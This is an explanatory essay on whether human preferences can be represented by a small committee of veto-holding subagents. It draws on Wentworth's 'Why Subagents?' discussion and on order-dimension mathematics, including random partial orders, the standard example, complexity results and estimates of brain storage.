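# Whether human preferences have special structure among all possible orderings of world states

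## What does it mean to describe a person's values as a committee of subagents?

Decision theorists usually model a person's preferences as a complete ranking of possible outcomes. They summarise the ranking with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. Completeness is a strong assumption because it requires a person to either prefer one of any two outcomes or be exactly indifferent between them, and someone weighing two careers may well do neither. A weaker model still requires preferences to be consistent but allows some pairs of outcomes to be unranked.

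A committee of utility functions, each with a veto, can reproduce any preferences of this weaker sort, at least over finitely many outcomes. The members of the committee are called subagents. The committee is a useful summary of a person's values if it has few members, such as five subagents with recognisable concerns. But an arbitrary ordering of enough outcomes can need as many as 10^40 subagents, which is too many to be a summary. So the model suits people only if human preferences have some structure that arbitrary orderings lack.

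### Four pizzas

The debate over that structure grew out of John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong. Its running example is an agent choosing among four pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and both toppings. The agent prefers any topping to plain cheese, and both toppings to either alone. If it has pepperoni or mushroom, it won't trade one for the other.

The agent favours pepperoni when it holds pepperoni and mushroom when it holds mushroom, so it refuses to swap either for the other and keeps its money. Its preferences seem contradictory, but they don't form a cycle, which is the harmful kind of contradiction. An agent with cyclic preferences would pay a cent to swap mushroom for pepperoni and another cent to swap back, ending with its original pizza and two cents less, and would do this as often as anyone offered.

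The agent is not indifferent either, because an indifferent agent would swap in either direction if the swap cost nothing. Suppose the menu gains a fifth item, pepperoni pizza with a free drink, which the agent prefers to pepperoni without one. If pepperoni and mushroom were tied, the agent would have to prefer pepperoni with the drink to mushroom. But if the two are unranked, an agent holding a mushroom pizza can still refuse to swap it for pepperoni, even with the drink. Two states are *incomparable* when neither is preferred and they are not tied, so a small improvement to one need not make it preferred to the other.

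The drink also shows why no single utility function fits. With only the four pizzas, we could assign 0 to cheese, 1 each to pepperoni and mushroom, and 2 to the pizza with both toppings. These scores get every strict preference right, but they represent the gap between pepperoni and mushroom as a tie. Treating gaps as ties no longer works once the fifth item is added, because mushroom would need the same score as pepperoni and the same score as pepperoni with a drink, while those two need different scores.

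Wentworth considers a fallback he calls a "weak" utility function, which guarantees only that *when* the agent prefers one state to another, the preferred state has the higher utility. Such a function always exists if the preferences contain no cycles, because the states can be ordered so that preferred states come later, and each state's position can serve as its utility. Two such orders are (cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both) and (cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both). Wentworth objects that choosing either order treats the missing preference between pepperoni and mushroom as a hidden one that an observer has failed to discover, when the agent may have a real preference for keeping whichever it already has.

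A commenter on the post asked what the agent does if it has neither pizza and must pick one. Wentworth answered that the preferences don't determine the choice, which would depend on internal workings that the model omits. This limits the model, which covers the changes an agent would accept from its current state but not every choice it might make among a set of options.

### Two members with a veto each

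Wentworth instead gives the agent two subagents. One wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other has the reverse preferences. Under their *unanimity rule*, the committee accepts a change only if it makes no subagent worse off. The first two columns below give the simplest numbers that match the post's verbal description of the subagents.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member | Pepperoni member, no ties | Mushroom member, no ties |
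|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Moving from cheese to pepperoni changes the pair of scores from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Neither member's score falls, so the committee accepts. Moving from pepperoni to mushroom changes the scores from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the pepperoni member objects. The mushroom member objects to the reverse move. Of the twelve possible swaps among the four pizzas, the committee accepts five, the same five that the agent in the example would accept.

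State y counts as at least as good as state x if the committee would accept a change from x to y. This relation is a *preorder*, a ranking that allows both ties and unranked pairs. Every state is at least as good as itself, and the relation is transitive, meaning that if y is at least as good as x, and z is at least as good as y, then z is at least as good as x. Two states tie if each is at least as good as the other, which happens when every member scores them equally. They are incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other, which happens when changing from one to the other would benefit one member and harm another.

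Keeping only the strict preferences leaves a *partial order*, a ranking without cycles in which some pairs may be left unranked. Roberts (1970), in *What If Utility Functions Do Not Exist?*, gives the usual formal conditions: the relation is transitive, and if y is preferred to x then x is not preferred to y. (Roberts uses "indifference" for any pair in which neither state is preferred, so his word covers gaps and ties alike.)

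A committee that decides unanimously cannot have cyclic preferences. If no member loses in going from x to y, and none loses in going from y to z, then none loses in going from x to z. A member who gains at one step and never loses ends up better off, so the steps cannot lead back to the starting state. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane use the same fact under uncertainty, where the strict preferences shared by two people with different beliefs and utilities form a strict partial order. They also apply it to individuals, holding that a person can have no strict preference between two acts without being indifferent between them.

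Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue in *Consequences of comparability* that all agents, rational or not, have complete preferences, which they derive from a principle about the logic of comparatives. If they are right, and preferences are also transitive, one subagent is enough to describe anyone's preferences. The pizza agent's refusals to trade would then need another explanation. One commenter on the post suggested that the agent might have an ordinary utility function with an added term for having the same pizza at both times. This would explain the refusals, and if the bonus for sameness outweighs the value of the drink, it would also explain why the drink makes no difference. But the utilities would then attach to histories of pizzas rather than to pizzas. A refusal to trade is therefore consistent with the agent having no ranking between two pizzas, but does not establish it.

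### Counting the members

A committee can reproduce any partial order over finitely many states, not only convenient ones like the pizza order. To prove this, take an unranked pair, x and y. Declare y better than x, and add whatever follows by transitivity. This creates no cycle, because a cycle would need an existing chain of preferences leading from y up to x, and the pair was unranked. Repeat this with the remaining unranked pairs until the ranking is complete. Then return to the original order and build a second complete ranking that starts by declaring x better than y. Do this for each pair unranked in the original order, and appoint one committee member for each ranking obtained. All the members share the original preferences, but at least two of them disagree about each originally unranked pair, so the committee is deadlocked on those pairs. Roberts credits the key step, extending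 a partial order to a complete one, to a theorem that Szpilrajn published in 1930.

With k unranked pairs, the construction uses up to 2k subagents, many of which may be redundant. The *order dimension* of a partial order is the smallest number of subagents that reproduces it under the unanimity rule. Mathematicians usually define it without mentioning committees. *Partial Orders of Dimension 2, Interval Orders, and Interval Graphs* (Baker, Fishburn and Roberts, 1970) defines it as the size of the smallest collection of complete rankings whose intersection, the set of preferences on which all the rankings agree, is the partial order. The idea goes back to Dushnik and Miller in 1941.

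Roberts states it in terms of scales of worth, where one state is preferred to another exactly when it is *strictly* higher on every scale. The first two columns of the table fail this test because the mushroom member gives cheese and pepperoni the same score. The last two columns fix this by having each member keep its main concern and use the other topping to break ties. Both members now strictly gain in exactly the same five swaps. The two ways of counting agree whenever at least one pair is unranked, so the choice between them doesn't matter.

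The pizza order has dimension 2, so the smallest committee that can represent it has two members. One member is not enough because a single complete ranking leaves no pair of options unranked, and the pizza order does.

With a third topping, say onion, and an agent that prefers one pizza to another only if it has all the same toppings and more, one member per topping is again enough, but two members are not. Some member must veto a change from pepperoni alone to mushroom and onion, and some member must veto a change from mushroom alone to pepperoni and onion. The same member can't do both, because it would have to rank pepperoni above mushroom-and-onion, mushroom-and-onion at least as high as mushroom, mushroom above pepperoni-and-onion, and pepperoni-and-onion at least as high as pepperoni, which is circular. By the same argument, a third member must veto a change from onion alone to pepperoni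 and mushroom.

The number of unranked pairs is a poor guide to the dimension. A commenter on *Why Subagents?* gave the case of someone who holds both human lives and beauty sacred. If each of a hundred states has a little less beauty than the last and a few more lives saved, this person ranks no two of them. That leaves 4,950 unranked pairs, but two subagents account for all of them.

Roberts wrote about military planning at RAND, using examples such as officers rated for promotion by several judges and transport systems that perform differently under different contingencies. He advised accepting that a utility function may not exist and looking for the lowest dimension one can get. He did not ask how high the dimension might be if the states are all the ways the world could be.

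### World states and memory

A *world state* is one complete way the world could be. If N yes/no features describe the world, there are n = 2^N states. Ten features give 1,024 states, and 300 give about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even a kitchen would take more than 300 features to describe fully.

Preferences that depend on the past further increase the number of subagents needed. Wentworth's example is someone who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. These preferences are incoherent if the only states are the two cities. Splitting each city by the traveller's history fixes this, because "New York, having come from Washington" and "New York, having come from Philadelphia" become different states that look the same from outside. There are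 now four states, with one preference within each history and no cycle. The preferences don't rank states with different histories against each other, because no choice open to the traveller leads from one history to the other. Two subagents are enough to represent these preferences.

Wentworth mainly had this use in mind for unranked pairs, and his motivating case is a financial market. Each trader refuses trades that would leave them worse off, so the veto is literal. The distribution of wealth among the traders acts as a hidden memory, because it depends on the route the market has taken and affects what the market as a whole will hold even after prices return to their old values. Wentworth concludes that a market has no utility function in general, although nobody can pump it for money. One commenter searched the economics literature for a general proof of this and reported finding none,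 but said that an informal argument is not difficult.

Splitting states is always possible, but each extra yes/no item of memory doubles n. Another commenter described an agent that tires of every topping as soon as it has tried it and then prefers any topping still untried, and asked whether a committee could model this without an unreasonable number of subagents. Wentworth replied that one would need a state for each current topping combined with each possible set of toppings already tried. With ten toppings that is 10 × 1,024, or about ten thousand states at most, where there had been ten. He did not know how many subagents the enlarged order would require. (He also thought a better model for this agent would be one that learns about toppings, with uncertainty in place of hidden memory.)

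### The question in the comments

A commenter proposed a general test for that worry. If the number of subagents grows faster than log n, where n is the number of world states, the commenter wrote, that is bad for the hypothesis that subagents are the right model. Since log₂ n equals N, the number of features, a committee that grows in proportion to log n also grows in proportion to the number of features. A committee that grew like the square root of n would have 2^150 members for three hundred features, or roughly 10^45. The commenter also argued that because the number of world states is exponential in the number of atoms, a committee growing faster than log n would eventually outnumber the atoms.

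Passing this test does not show much by itself. An agent choosing among pizzas with N possible toppings, and wanting all of them, needs exactly N subagents for its n = 2^N pizzas. This equals log₂ n, but it still requires a separate subagent for every feature of the world. The commenter recognized this problem and, after rough estimates for randomly generated orders, judged that even committees well below log n would be too big to make sense as a model of a human. But the estimates assumed that human preferences resemble a random order, and the commenter allowed that the conclusion might change if real preferences have "some special structure".

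A reply to the last point argued that human preferences very likely have special structure, since they do not look like a random sample from all possible partial orders over world states, or rather over people's *models* of the world. It gave three reasons.

One kind of structure is continuity. If a person's values are a list of utilities, one for each subagent, those utilities should not jump when the world changes gradually. They probably also obey a *Lipschitz bound*, meaning that moving a distance r changes a utility by at most L times r for some fixed L, since there is a limit to how much people can care about small changes. The reply's writer supposed that this must translate into some fact about the graph of preferences, but did not know which.

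Another is that people seem to have only one preferred way, or a handful of them, of dividing their model of the world into *axes of value*, such as health or beauty, along which states can be completely ranked. Different subagents would then attend to different axes, though the reply did not include a number of axes. The pizza committee is a small example, with two toppings and one member for each.

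The remaining reason is that people tend to value things that figure in their explanations of the world. Someone who stops believing in souls finds it hard to keep caring what happens to their soul after death. Hardly anyone cares about contrived properties like "grue", which in the reply's version means green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Here the reply borrows Wentworth's formulation that human values are a function of *latent variables*, quantities in a person's model of the world that they infer rather than observe directly. Wentworth regards this as the other half of the problem. The committee model describes the output of a person's values as several numbers instead of one, and latent variables are his best guess at the inputs.

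The reply concluded that together these restrictions should cut the number of possible orders dramatically, perhaps exponentially, "and therefore the number of subagents needed to describe them". But the exchange gives no argument that fewer possible orders would mean fewer subagents. Even if few orders are possible, each might still need an enormous committee.

### Behaviour and architecture

A subagent, as described so far, is a complete ranking and need not be a physical part of a mind. A committee of subagents describes which changes a person would accept. *Why Subagents?* goes further and suggests that the argument gives a theoretical basis for the old idea that people contain many subagents with competing wants, constantly negotiating over what to do. If someone could one day compute a person's preferences from a full map of the brain's connections, Wentworth would bet on their finding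 several separate optimisers rather than one.

A commenter objected that the theorem applies too broadly to show much about minds. If almost anything can be represented as having a utility function, saying that something has one is not very informative, and neither is saying that something can be represented as a committee. The commenter had thought that people who hold subagent theories of mind mean more than that a person's preferences are incomplete and free of cycles.

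Wentworth's reply has two parts. The first uses a comparison with physics to argue that the representation is not so easy to obtain. Moving an electron between two points in a static electric field takes the same energy whatever the route, so the field can be summarised by a single number at each point. The vast majority of possible vector fields lack this property. Having no cycles is likewise a serious restriction on behaviour, and many conceivable systems violate it.

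That is correct, and it answers the objection that *anything* can be represented as a committee. But every finite acyclic order can be represented as one, so learning that a person's preferences have a committee tells us only that they are acyclic. A bound on the number of members would tell us more.

In the second part of the reply, Wentworth uses evolution to support a conjecture about how minds are built. If an organism's decisions come from subagents with vetoes, a mutation that rearranges the subagents still yields an organism without cyclic preferences. If they come from another mechanism that happens to behave like a committee, almost any mutation will stop it from behaving like one, and the organism will start to waste resources. Designs that really contain subagents should therefore be much easier to improve through selection. The idea is reasonable, but the reply includes no biological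 evidence for it and assumes that rearranging the subagents leaves their vetoes intact.

Other commenters doubted that the subagents were the important part. One worked through several examples and concluded that the model's results came entirely from the unanimity rule, since parts of a mind that deliberate in some other way could produce almost any pattern of preferences, including cycles. Wentworth largely agreed, and made a more modest prediction about people, that a subagent usually has a veto over decisions that directly affect what it cares about. He thought this described well how people respond to trade-offs between sacred values. He has since come to doubt the committee model as a whole, and explains why in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

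## How many subagents would an arbitrary preference order need?

Suppose a person's preferences were drawn at random, with every partial order over n world states equally likely. Reproducing them would almost certainly require about n/4 subagents, and no partial order needs more than n/2. With ten yes/no features there are 1,024 states, so a random order would need about 256 subagents and no order would need more than 512. The commenter who raised the question under *Why Subagents?* got a far smaller answer, around the square root of log n, by using a different kind of random order that comes close to ranking every pair.

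### How many orders there are

Two states x and y allow three partial orders: x is preferred, y is preferred, or neither is. Three states allow 19. OEIS's *A001035*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives 219 for four states and 431,723,379 for eight. A person who describes the world with two yes-or-no features has four states to order, and a third feature makes eight. A fourth makes sixteen states and about 8 × 10^28 orders. Complete rankings become rarer as states are added, falling from 24 of the 219 orders on four states to about one in 10,700 of the orders on eight.

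Exact counts are known only up to nineteen states. Ayala (2026), in *The number of labeled partial orders and topologies on 19 points*, added the count for nineteen, a 39-digit number, by going through about 68 trillion orders on fifteen states. These counts exclude ties, but allowing ties would make little difference here, since it raises the total for nineteen states by less than 7 percent.

For larger n, we can get a lower bound on the number of partial orders by splitting the states into two equal layers, upper and lower, and leaving states in the same layer unranked. For each pair of one upper and one lower state, we can either prefer the upper state or leave the pair unranked. Every combination of these choices gives a valid partial order, because transitivity only adds a constraint when one state is above a second and the second is above a third, which can't happen with two layers.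 There are n/2 × n/2 = n²/4 such pairs, so there are at least 2^(n²/4) partial orders.

For eight states this gives 2^16, or 65,536, which is far too low. But the exponent, n²/4, is correct to leading order as the number of states n grows. Kleitman and Rothschild (1975), in *Asymptotic enumeration of partial orders on a finite set*, found a formula for the number of orders that has the same leading term in its exponent and a relative error that shrinks like 1/n.

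### What a committee of a given size can produce

A subagent without ties ranks the n states in one of n! ways. There are therefore at most (n!)^d committees of d subagents, and each produces exactly one partial order. So at most (n!)^d partial orders have dimension d or less. If (n!)^d is smaller than 2^(n²/4), a lower bound on the number of partial orders, some orders need more than d subagents.

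With 1,024 states, there are at least 2^262,144 preference orders. Each subagent has one of 1,024! complete rankings, which is about 2^8,769. Twenty-nine subagents can therefore produce at most about 2^254,301 orders, less than one in 2^7,800 of the total, so almost every order on 1,024 states needs at least 30 subagents.

The counting argument doesn't help when there are few states. With eight states, two subagents can have 40,320², or about 1.6 billion, pairs of rankings. That is more than the number of preference orders, so counting alone can't show that any order needs a third subagent. For a large number of states n, the argument gives a minimum of about n/(4 log₂ n) subagents, which grows far faster than log n.

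The bound is also weak because many different committees produce the same order, and the ceiling counts each committee separately. Erdős, Kierstead and Trotter (1991) note in *The Dimension of Random Ordered Sets* that this kind of simple count can't prove a bound larger than a constant multiple of n/log n for the random orders they study, so they had to avoid the overcounting.

### The largest committee any order needs

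The argument that the three-topping pizza menu needs three subagents used only six pizzas, the three with exactly one topping and the three missing exactly one. These six are a small example of the kind of order that needs the most subagents for its size. Plain pepperoni is worse than pepperoni with mushroom and pepperoni with onion, but it is unranked against mushroom with onion.

Now suppose there are m toppings. Let a_i be the pizza with only topping i, and let b_i be the pizza with every topping except i. Then b_j is preferred to a_i exactly when i and j differ. Order theorists call this ordering the *standard example*.

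For each i, a_i and b_i are unranked, so some subagent must put a_i above b_i. No subagent can do this for two values of i, because its ranking would be circular, just as with three toppings. The committee therefore needs at least m members. A committee of m is enough if each subagent i ranks all the other a's lowest, then b_i, then a_i, then all the other b's.

The standard example has 2m states and dimension m, half the number of states. Hiraguchi proved that no order on the same number of states has a higher dimension, provided there are at least four states. The maximum for 1,024 states is therefore 512. A person whose preferences reach this maximum would trade any of 512 states for any of the 512 others, with one exception per state. The exceptions are unrelated, and each needs its own subagent.

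An order can need nearly as large a committee as the standard example without matching its pattern exactly. In *The dimension of sparse and co-sparse random graph orders*, Gao and Kumar (2025) studied two layers of m states each. Each upper state is preferred to each lower state, except that any given pair has a small probability q of being unranked. The dimension stays close to m until q falls to around 1/m, when a typical state has only about one unranked partner in the other layer. A few unranked partners per state are therefore enough to require nearly m subagents. When q is smaller than 1/m, the dimension drops roughly in line with m²q, the expected number of unranked pairs between the layers.

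### What almost every order looks like

Kleitman and Rothschild derived their formula by showing that almost all orders have just three layers, meaning that the fraction with any other shape goes to zero as n grows. *Onset of the Asymptotic Regime for Finite Orders* (Henson, Rideout and colleagues, 2015) describes these layers in detail. About a quarter of the states are in the bottom layer, half in the middle and a quarter at the top. Every top state is preferred to every bottom state. Whether a state is preferred to a given state in the layer just below it is like an independent toss of a fair coin.

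Three layers allow as many coin tosses as two. There are n/4 × n/2 tosses between bottom and middle and the same number between middle and top, which adds up to n²/4. But there are roughly 2^(1.5n) ways to sort n states into three layers of these sizes, against 2^n for two layers, so three-layer orders are far more numerous. Adding a fourth layer reduces the number of tosses. If the layers have sizes s₁ to s₄ and tosses decide only pairs in neighbouring layers, the number of tosses is (s₁ + s₃)(s₂ + s₄) − s₁s₄. The first product is never more than n²/4, so the total is at least s₁s₄ below n²/4.

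So a typical order contains no chain of four states, each preferred to the one before. Anyone who prefers three dollars to two, two to one, and one to none, other things equal, has an atypical order. If special structure only means being atypical, then human preferences have it, but that is a very low standard. A typical order also leaves about five-eighths of all pairs unranked.

"Almost all" applies only when n is fairly large. Henson and colleagues used a computer to sample orders with up to 85 elements. For convenience, they weighted each order by the number of complete rankings consistent with it. The share of orders whose longest chain has three elements fell to under 3 percent as n went from 7 to 30, then climbed past 90 percent by n = 80. They put the start of the typical regime at n = 100 or more. The 32 states of a world described by five features are well short of that, though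 1,024 states would be well past it.

The three layers make it possible to work out the dimension. Erdős and colleagues proved that for almost all orders it lies between (n/4)(1 − c₁/log n) and (n/4)(1 − c₂/log n), where c₁ and c₂ are unspecified positive constants. The dimension is therefore a little below n/4, by a fraction that shrinks toward zero as n grows. At n = 1,024, the natural logarithm of n is only about 7, so the shortfall could still be noticeable, and n/4 = 256 is only a rough guide to the size of the committee.

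The n/4 figure comes from limiting how many unranked pairs one subagent can account for. If a bottom state x and a middle state y are unranked, some subagent has to rank x above y, since otherwise the committee would prefer y. In a single subagent's ranking, the highest bottom state can be above every middle state that it is unranked against. Anything below the second-highest bottom state is also below the highest, so the second-highest can be above y only if y is unranked against both. Because a coin toss decides whether each pair is unranked, the second-highest can be above only about half of the middle states that it is unranked against, the third about a quarter, and the fourth about an eighth. The same limit applies in reverse to the middle states that the subagent ranks lowest.

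So each subagent fully serves about one bottom state and one middle state, and helps the others by rapidly shrinking amounts. If many bottom states have no subagent of their own, many middle states also have none, and some unranked pair with one state from each group goes unserved. The committee therefore needs nearly one subagent per bottom state. It needs no more than that, because the same subagents can also serve the top layer.

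### The estimate in the comments

The commenter took figures from a theorem about random graph orders in Bollobás and Brightwell's *The dimension of random graph orders* (2013). Such an order starts with states numbered from 1 to n. For each pair, a separate coin toss lands heads with probability p, and heads means that the higher-numbered state is preferred to the lower. The order also includes every preference that follows from these by transitivity.

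The theorem, which Gao and Kumar state in full, covers values of p that are neither too close to 0 nor too close to 1. The dimension is almost surely between

√( log n / log(1/(1 − p)) ) and √( 4 log n / (3 log(1/(1 − p))) ),

give or take a factor that tends to 1 as n grows. With a fair coin, p = 1/2, the limits are simply √N and √(4N/3), where N is the number of features. Ten features give 3.2 to 3.7, so three or four subagents. (A review of *Random graph orders* reports an earlier conjecture of about √(2 log n/log 2), or √(2N), for the same quantity. The theorem's upper limit rules it out.)

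Such small committees are enough because transitivity ranks nearly all the pairs that the coin tosses leave unranked. With a fair coin, the toss for two states g places apart in the numbering leaves them unranked half the time. Each of the g − 1 states between them provides a two-step route from one to the other with probability 1/4, so the chance that the pair stays unranked is at most ½ × (¾)^(g−1). For states twenty places apart, that is about 0.2 percent. Summing over all pairs gives at most 2n unranked pairs on average. For 1,024 states, that is about 2,000 out of 523,776, or less than 0.4 percent, compared with more than 60 percent in a typical order.

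Many states are ranked against every other state. Bollobás and Brightwell (1997) call these *posts* in *The structure of random graph orders*. With a fair coin, about one state in twelve is a post, and *A Computation of the Expected Number of Posts in a Finite Random Graph Order* (2008) confirms that their number grows in proportion to n. Posts divide the order into short stretches, with every state in one stretch preferred to every state in the stretches below. A committee can handle each stretch separately and reuse the same members, so the whole order needs only as many subagents as the stretch that needs the most.

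A rough calculation explains the square root. A pattern that requires m subagents depends on roughly m² coin tosses, so the chance that it appears in any given place is about 2^(−m²). Among n places, the largest pattern we should expect to find has m² near log₂ n, so m is near √(log₂ n).

The comment's coefficients are somewhat off. It gives an upper limit of 2.43 √(log n) for p = 0.5, and a range from 15.1 to 20.2 times √(log n) for p = 0.01. You get these numbers if you take log(1/(1 − p)) to base 10 and leave the factor 4/3 outside the square root. The theorem has 4/3 inside the root, where it raises the upper limit by 15 percent instead of 33. Using base 10 would be fine if log n were also to base 10, but a reader who takes log n as a natural logarithm gets answers about 1.5 times too large. With natural logarithms throughout, the upper coefficient for p = 0.5 is 1.39. None of this changes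 the growth rate, which was what the commenter cared about.

The theorem's limits on p cause more problems. The comment also gives a figure for p = 0.99, but the theorem requires p to be at most 1 − 1/√(log n), which for p = 0.99 means more than 14,000 features. For p = 0.01, it requires p log log n to be large, and that product reaches 1 only with over 10^43 features. With only ten features, a different part of the theorem applies to p = 0.01, and it gives a dimension of some fixed multiple of 1/p.

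Here are the models together, first for ten features and then for a hundred.

| Order | Formula | N = 10 (n = 1,024) | N = 100 (n ≈ 1.3 × 10^30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph order, fair coin | √N to √(4N/3) | 3 to 4 | 10 to 12 |
| Almost every order, minimum from counting | n² / (4 log₂ n!) | 30 | 3 × 10^27 |
| Almost every order, Erdős and colleagues | slightly under n/4 | about 256 | about 3 × 10^29 |
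| Standard example (the maximum) | n/2 | 512 | 6 × 10^29 |

The formulas for random graph orders and for almost every order (third row) hold only in the limit of large n, so their entries for ten features are approximate. The counting minimum and the maximum hold exactly for finite n.

Going from ten features to a hundred multiplies the number of subagents by about three in the first row and by more than 10^26 in the others. The commenter thought even the first row's number, roughly the square root of the number of atoms in the world, was too large for a model of a human. By that standard, an arbitrary order would need far too many subagents.

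### Which random order is closer to a person?

The commenter expected real agents to have a fairly high p, because an agent who turns down a large share of trades will usually do badly. People probably rank more than three-eighths of the pairs they face. In that respect a random graph order resembles their preferences more closely, and it belongs to a very small class. Dhar showed in *Entropy and phase transitions in partially ordered sets* that the number of orders drops sharply, with a constant below 1/4 multiplying n² in the exponent, once the share of ranked pairs reaches 48/49. A fair-coin random graph order on 1,024 states is beyond that point.

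But an order can rank nearly every pair and still need many subagents. If 64 of 1,024 states form a standard example with m = 32, and the other 960 are ranked in a single line above them, only 1,024 pairs are unranked. That is about 0.2 percent of all pairs, and fewer than the fair coin may leave on average, but the order still needs 32 subagents. The committee stays small in a random graph order because the unranked pairs are scattered by chance over the whole ranking, with few in any one place. Human indecision need not be scattered this way, since someone may rank almost everything easily and have all their unranked pairs among careers, or among ways of treating a dying parent.

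The number of subagents needed depends heavily on p. Suppose we lower p to c/n, so that the tosses give each state about c direct preferences. When c is below 1, four subagents are enough, however many states there are. At c = 1, the random graph's many small pieces begin to join into one giant component. Bollobás and Brightwell had asked how many subagents are needed when c is above 1, and Gao and Kumar found that the number doesn't suddenly jump. For any fixed c, it stays below a constant multiple of c⁴e^c, whatever the value of n, and for large c it is at least about e^(c/6).

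The committee does become enormous at larger values of p. When p is around log n/n, so that each state has about log n direct preferences, the dimension is of order n/log n. That is 148 times an unknown constant for ten features, and 2 × 10^28 times an unknown constant for a hundred. The dimension falls after this peak, first in proportion to 1/p and eventually to the square root that the comment used. Depending on p, then, the same method can generate orders that need a committee of four and orders that need one nearly as large as an arbitrary order does.

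A more general result explains why very sparse preferences need few subagents. In *Poset dimension and maximum comparability degree*, Groenland, Montgomery and colleagues (2026) proved that if no state is ranked against more than k others, for k of at least 5, the dimension is at most 50 k log k, using the natural logarithm. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, so with k = 10 the limit is 1,151 subagents even for a hundred features. Erdős and colleagues had already shown that some orders need at least a constant multiple of k log k subagents, so only the constant can be improved.

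The proof starts with random rankings of the states, in which a given state comes ahead of k particular others with probability 1/(k + 1). About 10 k log n random rankings are enough to get every state ahead of every group it needs to be ahead of, but that number still depends on n. To remove this dependence, Groenland and colleagues assign each state one of k^5 colours (where k is now one larger than the original) and shuffle the colours instead. They then show that some colouring works for every state at once.

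The bound is of little use for human preferences, though. In a world with a hundred features, someone who can compare each state with even one in a million of the others has a k of about 10^24.

### Finding the smallest committee

Even with a complete list of someone's preferences, working out how many subagents they need would be hard. There is a fast test for whether two are enough, but Yannakakis proved in 1982 that the problem is NP-complete for three or any larger fixed number, so no known method solves it in time polynomial in the number of states, n. In 2013 Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai showed that, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false, no polynomial-time method can always get within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the right answer, for any fixed ε above 0. Since the answer never exceeds n/2, this rules out almost any useful guarantee on how accurate a fast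 approximation would be.

In practice, one can look for bounds on the number of subagents needed. A committee that reproduces the preferences gives an upper limit, and a standard example within the preferences gives a lower limit, though this can be far too low. By a rough count, the largest standard example in a typical order on 1,024 states gives a lower limit of a few dozen at most, while the order needs something like 256 subagents.

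## Does a smaller range of possible preferences mean fewer subagents?

A smaller range of possible preferences does not in general mean fewer subagents, because even a very small set of orders can consist entirely of ones that need the largest possible number of subagents. The reply under *Why Subagents?* was still right that human preferences come from a tiny part of the possible orders. We can show this without knowing what people value, because a brain can't store enough information to pick out an arbitrary order.

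### What a brain can store

A memory of B bits has 2^B possible states. If a person's brain state determines their preferences, brains that store B bits can hold at most 2^B different preference orders in total.

One way to estimate B is from synapses, the connections between neurons, whose strengths change with experience. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured synapses in electron microscope images of the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. They compared pairs of synapses where the same output fibre connects twice to the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair have had the same history of signals, so a difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets it. Sizes within a pair typically varied by about 8 percent, while sizes across the whole sample varied by a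 factor of 60. At that precision, the range contains about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse.

The human neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, has about 150 trillion synapses according to *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003). At 4.7 bits each, they store about 7 × 10^14 bits. There are at least 2^(n²/4) partial orders on n states, so distinguishing among them takes at least n²/4 bits. Thirty yes/no features give about a billion states, which would require about 2.9 × 10^17 bits, some 400 times what the synapses can store. Even twenty-six features would exceed that capacity. This is only arithmetic on published figures that researchers collected for other purposes.

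The 4.7-bit figure comes from twenty pairs of synapses in three rats, and Bartol and colleagues present it as a lower bound. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues reanalysed the hippocampal data in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024) and got 4.1 to 4.59 bits. A different method in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits, depending on the population of synapses. The number of synapses is also uncertain, though *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports a similar average, 164 trillion, for five young men. Any combination of these figures still gives twenty-six features. Each extra feature multiplies n²/4 by four, so even a thousandfold error in B changes the number of features by only about five.

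The neocortex is only part of the brain, and the brain can store information in the pattern of its connections as well as in their strengths. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, estimated how much computer storage a full map of the brain's synapses, including their locations and sizes, would take. His highest estimate, which assumes 138 billion neurons with 30,000 synapses each, is 95 petabytes, or about 7.6 × 10^17 bits. Thirty-one features give more possible orders than even that many bits could distinguish.

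For a world with 300 features, n²/4 is about 10^180, so human preferences must come from a tiny fraction of the possible orders. But the same is true of any agent with a memory of this size, whatever it wants, so we can't infer anything about the form of human preferences from the storage limit.

### Small families with large committees

A smaller range of possible preferences doesn't guarantee fewer subagents. Even a range containing a single order can require n/2 subagents for n states, because that order could be the standard example. With thirty binary features, we can use the first to divide the states into a's and b's, and the other twenty-nine to number the states in each group. The agent prefers every b to every a except the one with the same number. A brain could easily store this rule and apply it to any two states, but a committee would need 2^29 (about 537 million) subagents to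 reproduce the same preferences.

A family of possible preferences can need more subagents than a far larger family, even when both families contain many orders. Consider all the ways of arranging 1,024 states into a standard example. We can list the states in any of 1,024! sequences, call the first half a's and the second half b's, and match them up in order. Shuffling the 512 matched pairs changes nothing, so there are 1,024!/512! different standard examples, or about 2^4,894. Each of these needs 512 subagents, while each of the roughly 2^8,769 complete rankings of the same states needs only one.

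Restricting preferences to a random sample of orders wouldn't help either. Almost all orders need about n/4 subagents each, so the orders in the sample almost certainly would too, however small the sample. A restriction can reduce the number of subagents only if it excludes orders with high dimension.

The reply relies on a small range of preferences implying few subagents, but the implication holds only in the other direction. If everyone's preferences need only a few subagents, the range of human preferences must be small, because d subagents can produce at most (n!)^d orders. With thirty features, five subagents can produce at most about 2^(1.5 × 10^11) of the at least 2^(2.9 × 10^17) possible orders.

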